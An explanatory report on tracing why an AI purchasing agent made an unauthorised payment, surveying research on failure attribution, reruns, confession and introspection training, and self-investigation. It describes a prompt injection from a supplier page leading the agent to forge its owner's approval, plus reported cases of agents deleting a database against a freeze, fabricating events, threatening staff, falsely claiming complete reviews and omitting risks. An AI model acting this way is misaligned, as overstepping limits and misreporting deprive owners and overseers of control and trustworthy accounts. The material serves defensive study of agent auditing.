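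On 300 text records from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers insert the errors, DeFA reached 80.3%. Much of that figure is due to the benchmark, since the simplest original method, using the same model (GLM-5.2), scored 69.7% on Who&When Pro and 17.9% on Who&When. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the newer benchmark's single-agent records because scores on them are nearly at the maximum. The purchasing agent also works alone, but an error that develops naturally may be harder to spot than one inserted into an otherwise sound run. Investigators may also have less information, since *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that real cases often lack the correct answer that the benchmark supplies.

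In DeFA, a model reads the record, without rerunning anything, and judges whether a correction would have saved the task. The rule that the earliest error counts is a scoring convention, not a finding about causes. If the agent accepted the web page's instruction at entry 32 and compaction dropped the rule about phoning at entry 40, correcting either might have prevented the payment, but the benchmark's rule would attribute the failure entirely to entry 32.

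### Reruns and delayed effects

The direct way to test whether a piece of text caused an action is to remove the text and run the agent again. But models choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. An investigator who removes the web page, reruns the agent once and sees no payment therefore has little evidence that the page caused the payment. Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded runs in their tests for this reason.

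Repeating the test helps distinguish the instruction's effect from chance. Suppose the agent pays in 18 of 20 reruns with the instruction and in 2 of 20 without it. The difference is 80 percentage points, give or take about 20, which is convincing. If the counts were 12 and 8, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the investigator would need around 100 reruns of each version to reliably detect a true difference of that size.

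Scoring the recorded payment with leave-one-out avoids the randomness, but it can miss earlier influence. After reading the page, the agent may have written "I'll pay the new account" in entry 33 and repeated the plan in entry 46. By entry 48, those sentences would be enough to produce the payment, so removing the page would barely change the payment's score. Leave-one-out on the final context measures only the page's direct effect at the last step. To measure its total effect, the investigator has to go back to entry 31 and let everything after it change.

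With persistent memory, the delay between a text and the action it causes can span several runs. AgentTracer can in principle trace a saved note back to the run that created it. Yao and colleagues tried this on 45 cases and found the entry point in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small to generalize from. MemoryDojo showed that notes also get copied, and each copy may be enough to cause the action. Deleting one copy and rerunning the agent then misleadingly shows zero effect, as in the example with two copies, so the investigator has to remove all the copies together.

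Attackers can exploit this by putting the same instruction on several pages. The published tests of adaptive attacks are only partly reassuring. AttnTrace held up against an attack optimised to evade it. Dong and colleagues' probes still detected injections that another model had rewritten until they worked, but neither of the adaptive attacks in that study was optimised against the probe.

### Testing entry 31

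The owner first needs the exact request that led to the payment. Compaction probably replaced the web page with the summary in entry 40. If so, the request no longer contains the page, and the owner can't remove it from there. The page could then have influenced the payment only through the summary or the agent's later messages, so the test has to start from entry 31.

Next, the owner should make a clean copy of the page by removing only the embedded instruction. The rest of the page may contain the supplier's invoice or account number, and without that information the agent couldn't make the same payment, whatever its reasons. The harness then produces a new summary from the clean history, and the agent continues from there with a simulated bank. The owner can reuse recorded tool results as long as the agent makes the same calls.

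If the agent runs on one of the newest Claude models, changing an earlier message makes the API reject or drop the old reasoning. The owner should therefore discard the old reasoning in every version of the test. Otherwise only the original history would include reasoning, and a difference in the agent's behavior might come from that rather than from the page.

Running the agent about 20 times with each combination of the page's instruction and the owner's approval gives four payment rates.

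| The agent usually pays | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Whenever the instruction is present | The page caused the payment, and the approval made little difference |
| Whenever the approval is present | The approval caused it, and the agent ignored the page |
| If either is present | Each was enough, so removing only one would have changed nothing |
| Only if both are present | The payment needed both |
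| Even if neither is present | The cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in another entry |

An auditor needs the same model version and enough of the record to rebuild the requests, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. The result is a statement about probabilities, such as "the instruction raised the chance of payment from 10% to 90%", and can't prove what happened in the original run.

The table also assumes that entry 47 came from outside the agent. If the agent wrote the approval itself, the web page may have caused it to do so. The owner should then leave entry 47 out of every version and count how often the agent invents an approval again. Keeping the entry in would make the page look harmless, because even with the page removed, the agent would still pay because of an approval that only the page had led it to write.

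## Training models to report on their own past

Running the purchasing agent 80 times to explain one payment is slow and expensive. It would be easier if training could teach the agent to answer questions about its own history. Several groups have tried this, and their models became more accurate, at least on questions like those in the training, but it is less clear what the models learned.

### Rewarding the right answer

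Nguyen and colleagues, who asked models whether they had meant to give a harmful reply, also tried to train them to answer more accurately. For nine of their ten models, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while keeping the original weights fixed. They left out the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, because of its cost. The correct answer was yes if the model had produced the reply unaided and no if the reply began with an attacker's words.

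To get training examples, they sampled up to 16 answers per case from each model, and a small classifier sorted these into right and wrong. They then compared three methods. In supervised training, the model imitated between 2,288 and 3,669 right answers. In preference training, it learned to favour right answers over wrong ones, using between 204 and 836 pairs. In reinforcement learning, it wrote four new answers to each question, and the reward for each was the classifier's estimated probability that it was right.

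The training requests came from three collections of harmful requests, and the 584 test requests came from a fourth. All three methods widened the recognition gap on all six models with at least 8 billion parameters. These models' gaps ranged from 2.6 to 59.9 percentage points before training and from 6.0 to 70.5 afterwards. Results for the three smaller models were mixed. Preference training raised Llama-3.2-3B's gap from 2.7 to 64.7 points, but Gemma-3-4B never classified its own replies as its own more often than it did prefilled ones.

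A gap can widen because the model identifies more prefilled replies or because it stops denying that it wrote its own. The table shows these two effects separately for preference training, which gave the widest gap on four of the six larger models.

| Model | Own replies disowned, before | After | Prefilled replies disowned, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 28.9% | 80.8% | 95.9% |
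| Qwen3-8B | 40.9% | 7.0% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.3% | 7.2% | 79.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.2% | 40.1% | 67.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55.5% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 76.5% |

The two Qwen models caught fewer prefilled replies than before training, and the gap between their detection and false-alarm rates widened only because they made fewer false alarms. Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 7.0%, is too high for routine checks, in which nearly all transcripts are genuine. The classifier that selected or rewarded the training answers also graded the test, so some of the improvement may come from phrasing that the classifier recognises more easily.

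### Worse answers and weaker defences

The training did not carry over to a differently worded question. When Nguyen and colleagues asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", Llama-3.1-8B's gap fell from 12.7 points before training to between 0 and 5.3 afterwards. Gemma-3-12B's fell from 21.2 points to between 13.2 and 16.4. Gemma-3-27B already denied tampering more often when it had occurred than when it hadn't, and all three training methods made this worse. The other six models had almost no gap on this question before training, and training did not produce a useful one.

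Training also made most models more likely to go along with a prefill. Reinforcement learning taught Gemma-3-27B to say afterwards that it hadn't meant a harmful reply, but the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer rose from 39.6% to 68.2%.

The size of this effect depends on which safety classifier judges the replies. With a larger version of the classifier, 26 of the 27 combinations of model and method showed an increase, but only Gemma-3-27B's exceeded 7 points. For Gemma-3-4B, the increase was 26 to 28 points with the smaller version and 5 to 6 with the larger one.

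Nguyen and colleagues think the likely cause is that a model uses the same weights at every position in a text. To answer the final question, it has to process the prefilled reply with the weights it would also use to continue that reply. Training the answer therefore changes how the model continues such text, even though the training didn't reward continuations. More specifically, they suggest that recognition depends heavily on the refusal mechanism, so training one may damage the other.

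They did not test these explanations against each other. One test would be to train a second adapter on the same transcripts with an unrelated question, such as how many sentences the reply contains. If compliance rose just as much, processing prefilled text during training would be enough to cause the problem. If it rose only with the recognition question, the link to refusal would be the better explanation. A general loss of safety training seems less likely, at least for Gemma-3-27B, because its compliance with harmful requests rose by less than 4 points without a prefill.

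*Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids the side effect. Its adapter also learns to give honest reports, but the software switches it off while the model writes ordinary answers, so the training can't change those answers.

### Training models to confess

Other researchers train models to admit what they did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

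In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but got the counts wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had failed.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were unlike its training and designed to provoke cheating and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all cases, not just those with violations, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half of cases and 44% if it did so in a tenth. The announcement gives no average false-alarm rate.

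In a further experiment, the model learned to fool a weak judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that convinces the judge. That reasoning doesn't extend well to the origin of a message, because if the judge sees only the transcript, a false claim that "the owner wrote entry 47" is as easy to defend as a true one.

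Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler training signal. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two versions of each, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer, for 770 examples. Each example ended with a follow-up question about whether the answer was true, and an honest reply. They trained the model on the wrong answers as well as the honest replies, so that it would be admitting mistakes it actually tended to make.

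The test was much harder than the training. In four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, the system prompt gave the model an objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective secret. Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having an objective like this. With it, the model admitted the objective almost every time, and it made false admissions in 0% to 1% of cases where there was none. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

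The secret instruction was still in the model's context when Li and colleagues questioned it, so the training taught the model to disclose text that it could still read. The model also disclosed its objectives whether or not it had achieved them, and its success rate ranged from 45% to 100%. Its disclosures were therefore good evidence of the instructions it had received, but not of whether it had carried them out.

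### Detecting changes inside the model

A third kind of training teaches models to notice changes to their activations. Lindsey found that Claude models can sometimes do this without special training and name the concept that researchers added. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to do it more reliably. They added patterns for 500 concepts to the models' activations and trained the models to report the change and name the concept. A quarter of the examples paired a pattern with a prompt that suggested a different concept, an eighth used random noise, and an eighth had no change.

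On 121 new concepts, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of the changes, up from 7.9% before training, while Llama 3 8B detected 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm in 125 unaltered trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. In further tests that varied where the change was made, Gemma 2 9B had false-alarm rates of 4% to 6%.

Detection depended on how closely a pattern resembled those used in training. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed the patterns by other methods, Gemma detected up to 96% of the most similar ones and between 1% and 9% of the least similar. After training, patterns designed to produce wrong answers succeeded more often in all five models tested, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Qwen's compliance with harmful requests also rose from 1% to 23%, even without any change to its activations.

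A model may also report an internal state accurately without drawing on that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report how active a neuron was at a given word. The reports were accurate on new text, but when the researchers changed the neuron's value, many reports didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to predict the value from the surrounding text, which the researchers call causal bypass.

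Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also replacing the values during training and requiring the model to report the replacement. The improved models could report on word positions they hadn't trained on, but not on new neurons or layers. When the adapter was active for the question but not while the model read the text, reports on ordinary text stayed accurate, but reports on replaced values fell to chance. A separate reporting adapter like the one in *Split Personality Training* might have the same weakness.

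A model can also pass a test of altered activations without a general ability to inspect its own computation, because the alteration can leave an obvious trace. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered how a model processed one of nine sentences and asked it which one. At the best setting, the open model OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. But the trace was obvious enough for a simple linear classifier to find the altered sentence very early in the model's training, when the model's own answers were still at chance. The classifier performed above chance even on networks with random weights.

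Detecting changes to activations would be of little use to the purchasing agent anyway. It rereads an old run from the stored text, so a change to its activations during that run is gone unless it affected what the agent wrote.

### What an honest agent can't know

Training for honesty helps when the agent has the relevant facts but might not disclose them. If the owner asks whether the agent paid without phoning, a complete context contains the rule in entry 12, the payment in entry 48 and no phone call between them. A model trained to confess should be more likely to admit the violation. If its list of instructions included the one from the supplier's web page, the owner would also learn that the agent had treated the page as a source of orders.

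Training can't teach a model to tell who wrote entry 47 if nothing in its context shows the difference. Suppose two runs produce the same context, but the owner typed the approval in one and an employee inserted it in the other. The model receives the same tokens both times, so it has the same probability of giving each possible answer. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, for example about ambiguous instructions. An agent that mistakes a forged approval for its owner's is confused in the same way, and it can honestly report that it followed instructions.

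The training should therefore reward the agent for saying how sure it is. The reward in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment recognised only two kinds of answer. Instead, the agent could state a probability p that an entry is forged and receive the penalty

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the entry is forged and 0 if it is genuine. If a share q of the entries that look like this one are forged, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. The agent does best by reporting the true share. But if half of the training examples are forged, it will learn to give probabilities that are far too high for ordinary records, and the investigator will have to adjust them.

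### Where the labels come from

Training a model to report on its own past requires examples in which the true source of each input is known. Researchers can easily make these by inserting false turns themselves. Natural examples are scarce because usually nobody records the truth when an agent invents its owner's approval or a harness mislabels an email, and an employee who edits a log to hide a theft won't label the edit. Researchers therefore train and test mostly on their own forgeries, and a model can learn to spot features specific to those forgeries instead of learning to recognise tampering in general.

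In Nguyen and colleagues' results, such a shortcut could account for nearly all of Qwen3-8B's recognition gap after preference training. Of the trained model's prefilled replies, 61.0% were harmful, compared with 4.8% of the replies it produced unaided. Disowning every harmful reply and claiming every safe one would therefore produce a gap of 56.2 points, and the model's actual gap was 57.0. This doesn't prove that the model used the shortcut, and on Llama-3.1-8B the shortcut would explain only 47.6 of the 67.0 points. Testing the trained models with the harmless prefill on an unrelated topic would help settle the question, but the researchers report that test only for models without the extra training.

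*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that already censor certain topics, so nobody has to train them to deceive. The study had these models judge whether their own responses were truthful. General honesty training improved the judgements of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but not those of Qwen3-32B.

A company could get provenance labels from its own records. If the harness logs every compaction, retry and password removal, and the provider keeps the original responses, a program can find and label turns that changed in normal use. These would be real alterations with known causes, but few would be malicious, so researchers would still have to create malicious ones themselves.

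### A better experiment

In the training set, a turn's appearance should not predict who wrote it. Wang and colleagues partly achieved this in their tests by using questions about trivial preferences. For an agent, the set should include cases where each likely shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Case | Correct answer | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful action that the agent really took | Mine | Disowning anything bad |
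| A harmless turn written by another model | Not mine | Claiming anything harmless |
| A genuine run that someone saved and reloaded | Mine | Reacting to a change in format |
| A genuine run with one tool result deleted | Incomplete | Looking only for unfamiliar wording |
| A forged turn identical to what the agent would write | Can't tell | Always giving a definite answer |

Researchers should exclude some kinds of tampering, and some of the models that write the forgeries, from training. Otherwise, a high score may only show that the agent recognises forgeries like those it was trained on. More varied training may also help the agent generalise. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to describe behaviours they acquired in earlier training, reports much broader generalisation than its predecessor after using more diverse examples and adding a round of preference training.

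Each case needs several questions, including pairs with opposite answers, such as "Did you write entry 48?" and "Did someone else write entry 48?" An agent that tends to say yes will get one of them wrong. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) checked for this tendency by altering models' activations and then asking questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Some questions should appear only in the test. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trained models to say which sentence researchers had altered, then tested whether they could also say which of two alterations was stronger.

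A second model should train on the same transcripts and take the same test. If it identifies turns forged in the agent's name just as well as the agent does, the agent has learned to spot forgeries rather than to recognise its own work. The owner could then use the second model instead of asking the agent under investigation.

The test also needs thousands of untampered runs to measure the false-alarm rate. It should repeat the prefill and injection attacks before and after training, because an agent that reports forged approvals more accurately but also obeys them more often could do its owner more harm than good.

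## When an agent's investigation of itself can be believed

Even with good training, the purchasing agent's account of its own payment is weak evidence. The agent rereads the text that may have misled it, and it may see a summary instead of the original record. It may also be able to change the notes and files it consults. If something is missing, it can fill the gap with a plausible story.

### Two false accounts

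In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, kept notes because the shop's full history didn't fit in its context. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, the company that helped run the experiment. Nobody named Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

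After staff objected, Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, someone there told Claudius that it had been modified, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to normal.

The note would be dangerous in an audit because it explains the strange behaviour so well. An agent in a later session, with only the notes to go on, would have no reason to doubt it, and a hash chain would have shown only that the note was unaltered. To check whether the explanation was true, someone would have had to ask the security team.

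In the second case, in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work. In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin says the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin then restored the data.

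The agent's confession was therefore right about the deletion but wrong about the damage. The agent also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A log can confirm which queries and commands it ran, but not that it panicked. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he knows now.

### Reports that contradict the record

Agents sometimes make false reports even when they have the information they need. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, much as an agent would review its own records. The files fitted in each model's context, and a file counted as covered if the agent read a single distinctive line of it. The agent still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete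 reviews, it falsely claimed that the review was complete, contradicting its own transcript. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap.

Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that covered every file. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to all agent work. But even after OpenAI had started rewarding honest admissions of failure, its GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews.

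In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or objected to a coding agent. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them. This is a share of visible complaints, so it leaves out false reports that nobody caught.

An agent may leave something it noticed out of its final report. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simple data task in a folder containing a planted Python file. The file had the same name as a trusted library module, so Python could load it instead of that module and run its hidden code. The hidden code ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models. The agents' transcripts showed some awareness of the risk in 46 of those 62 trials, but only 13 final reports mentioned it. In three of those 13 reports, the agent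 denied that the code had run, though in one of those trials it had run 19 times.

The hidden code only wrote a harmless marker file, which the agents deleted in six trials and overwrote in four. Yang and colleagues could still reconstruct what had happened because a monitor outside the agents' environment had recorded every file change. If an agent audits its log with a Python script in a folder that also contains untrusted files, the same trick could undermine the audit, because a planted module could make every hash appear to match.

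Ordinary summaries leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the messages referred to about one action in 11. Summaries are partly meant to leave things out, but the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. An agent that planned to phone the supplier but didn't may therefore give an account closer to the plan than to the log.

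Some agents may also deliberately conceal what they did. Records that the agent can't change are the best protection against this, as they are against honest mistakes.

### Leniency towards its own actions

Even an agent that has all the facts may judge its own actions too kindly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this by having ten models rate the same action in different parts of a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

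One experiment had models rate fixes for real software bugs, using the software's own tests to determine which fixes worked. In a new conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated its good fixes from its bad ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, mainly because GPT-5 rated its bad fixes higher. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's fixes even when the format presented them as Claude's own. GPT-5 could therefore recognise its mistakes, but less reliably when they appeared as its own work.

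In another test, closer to the payment case, the models had followed instructions hidden in code comments and written insecure code. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as their own. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Large differences in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

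Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and longer reasoning didn't consistently help. The best remedy was to move the action to a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long runs or compacted histories, and newer models have replaced the ones they used. But the remedy takes almost no effort. The owner can open a new session, quote the payment in a user message and ask whether it was reasonable.

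### Why the agent should still investigate

The agent can search 60 entries in seconds and write a program that converts the bank's records into the log's format. It also has the details of the task. The supplier's earlier invoices may already be in its context, whereas an outside investigator may not realise that the account in entry 48 should match them.

An unreliable answer can still be a useful lead. If an agent says "You approved it in entry 47", the claim may be false, but the owner knows which entry to check first. In the planted-file experiment, the agents mentioned the risk far more often in their working comments than in their final reports, so an investigator should also ask for the full transcript.

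The agent can therefore propose checks and help write them, but it shouldn't be the only one to report the results. The owner should have someone review the code, run it outside the agent's workspace and send the output straight to the owner. Otherwise the agent may misread or misreport a correct result.

### Five possible investigators

The owner could question the agent in the same session, give the logs to a fresh copy, use a different model, run fixed code or ask a person to investigate. The table shows what each can contribute to answering the four questions.

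| Investigator | Origin | Integrity | Completeness | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Mostly repeats the label | Needs a program | Needs outside records | Gives reasons it can't verify |
| Fresh copy with only the logs | Mostly repeats the label | Needs a program | Needs outside records | Suggests causes to test |
| Different model | May notice cues the agent missed | Needs a program | Needs outside records | Suggests causes to test |
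| Fixed code | Checks signatures and finds text in the provider's copies | Compares hashes with an outside checkpoint | Finds events that only one record contains | Runs the agent repeatedly and counts the results |
| Person | Remembers writing a message, or can ask others | Needs a program | Can recall events that nobody logged | Decides whether the test was fair |

A fresh copy of the agent avoids much of the leniency if it receives the logs as quoted material rather than as its own turns. It also has no commitment to the original session's account of what happened. But it has the same weights, so the same labels and hidden instruction can mislead it.

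A different model may share more errors than the owner expects. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Errors by leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between the leading models and small open ones. A small model's mistakes would therefore be more independent, but it would also make more of them.

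Another weakness of using a second model to check the first one's claims is that the second model may accept unsupported ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small Claude model judge whether logs supported the claims in agents' reports, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader rejected, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

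Fixed code doesn't make these errors, but the rules it applies may be wrong. It also can't determine whether a reworded summary still contains the rule about phoning. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which a model extracts the relevant facts and fixed rules make the decision. An injected instruction could still corrupt the facts, so the program should save the passage each fact came from for a person to check.

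People have different weaknesses. The owner may have forgotten typing the approval, and the employee who administers the log may have forged it. Anyone who reads only the agent's summary will repeat its mistakes. The owner should have someone with no stake in the answer check the original records.

### Asking the same model five times

Suppose the owner asks five copies of the agent whether entry 47 is genuine, and all five say yes. Each copy is right 75% of the time, whether the entry is genuine or forged, so one "yes" is three times as likely for a genuine entry as for a forged one (75% against 25%). If the copies made their mistakes independently, five yeses would be 3⁵, or 243, times as likely for a genuine entry as for a forged one.

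Now suppose that in 20% of cases the text misleads every copy in the same way, and that in the other 80% each copy has an independent 6.25% chance of error. Each copy is still right 75% of the time. The probability of five "yes" answers is 0.8 × 0.9375⁵, or about 58%, for a genuine entry and just over 20% for a forged one, almost entirely because of the shared mistake. The ratio is about 2.9, so five unanimous answers are slightly weaker evidence than a single "yes", which has a ratio of 3.

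A model can repeat the same mistake across samples. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that three further samples all supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors on trivia questions and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. More reasoning may make this worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that it makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Agreement can also come from a superficial cue. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that some of a model's apparent confidence on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the answers.

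Using several models helps only a little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, nine models had a correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. For the GPT, Claude and Grok models in the other study, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.41 votes.

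Repeating the question is still useful if the answers differ, because that shows the owner that the answer is unstable. If all the answers agree, the owner should look for a different kind of evidence.

### The verdict on the payment

Suppose the owner's phone normally signs approvals, although the payment tool doesn't yet require a signature. The accountant has a checkpoint from the end of the run, and the model's provider has kept copies of the requests and responses. The agent says the owner approved the payment. A program run outside the agent's workspace finds that entry 47 matches the checkpoint but has no valid signature. It also finds that, in the provider's copies, the model's response just before the payment ends with "Approved, pay it", and the next request contains the same words as a user turn.

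The owner can combine this evidence using odds:

final odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Each likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of a piece of evidence under one explanation, divided by its probability if the owner typed the message. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

- Before looking at the evidence, the owner gives an 80% probability to having typed the message and forgotten it, and 5% to each of four other explanations. The prior odds of each alternative are therefore 5 to 80, or 1/16.
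- The agent would name the owner 95% of the time if the owner had typed the message and 90% of the time otherwise, which gives a ratio of about 0.95.
- An entry added after the run would have a 1% chance of matching the checkpoint, for example because someone had also replaced the accountant's copy.
- The owner forgets to sign one approval in 20. The other explanations would always leave the message unsigned, so the ratio is 20.
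- If the model didn't write the approval, there is a 1% chance that its response would contain the words anyway, perhaps as a suggested reply. If it did write the approval, they would certainly be there, so the ratio is 100.

| Explanation | Prior odds | Agent's statement | Checkpoint | No signature | Provider's copy | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague typed it on the owner's computer | 1/16 | 0.95 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1.2 |
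| Someone added it after the run | 1/16 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The harness misfiled a sentence from an email | 1/16 | 0.95 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1.2 |
| The agent wrote it | 1/16 | 0.95 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 119 |

The odds are relative to those of the owner having typed the approval message, which are set to 1. Dividing each figure by the total gives a 97% probability that the agent wrote the message and less than 1% that the owner did. Taken alone, the agent's own statement would have raised the probability that the owner typed the message only from 80% to 81%.

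Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. The provider's copy of the next request shows that entry 47 existed during the run, but the checkpoint already shows that, so including both would count the same fact twice.

The owner still needs to know why the agent paid. Reruns can test this if they start from entry 31 and leave out entry 47. Suppose the agent invents an approval and pays in 13 of 20 reruns with the page's hidden instruction, and in 1 of 20 without it. About 12 of the 13 payments would be due to the instruction. If the original run was typical, and the instruction never prevents a payment that would otherwise happen, the odds are about 12 to 1 that the agent wouldn't have paid without the instruction.

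Suppose the provider's copies show that the model received entry 12, but that the rule about phoning is missing from all three copies of the summary in entry 40. In that case, compaction lost the rule. Suppose also that the log contains every event in the bank's and provider's records.

Most likely, the supplier's page led the agent to make the payment after compaction had dropped the rule that should have stopped it. The agent wrote its own approval, and the harness labeled it as the owner's. The answer "You did, in entry 47" was wrong, although the agent may have been reporting the label accurately. The records don't show who put the instruction on the page, so the owner would have to ask the supplier.

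### What to report when evidence is missing

If the provider's copies have expired, the same calculation gives a 22% probability that the owner typed the message. A colleague, a misfiled email and the agent are each about 26% likely to be the source. The owner probably didn't approve the payment, but nobody can say who or what did. With only the agent's statement, the probability that the owner typed the message would be 81%, and the most likely explanation would be wrong.

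The agent should report which explanations remain possible instead of choosing the one that sounds best. It should also distinguish a check that found nothing from a check that it couldn't make.

| Unsupported answer | What the agent can report |
|---|---|
| "You approved the payment." | Entry 47 has a user label and no signature. I can't establish who wrote it. |
| "Nobody changed the log." | The chain is valid, but I had no outside checkpoint to compare it with. |
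| "The record is complete." | I compared the log with the bank's record, but the provider's copies have expired. |
| "I paid because of your approval." | The approval came just before the payment. Nobody has tested whether it caused it. |
| "I forgot the rule about phoning." | The rule is in entry 12 but not in the stored summary. I can't tell whether I had it when I paid. |

The report should list every record the agent opened. Agents often claim to have read more than they did, so a program should compare that list with the agent's tool calls. Each result from a program should come with the program's original output, separate from the agent's interpretation.

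Finally, the agent should identify the missing record that would best distinguish the remaining explanations, who might hold it, and when it will expire. In this case, the record is the provider's copy of the response just before the payment. Some providers delete such copies within days, so the agent should ask the owner to request it before continuing the investigation.
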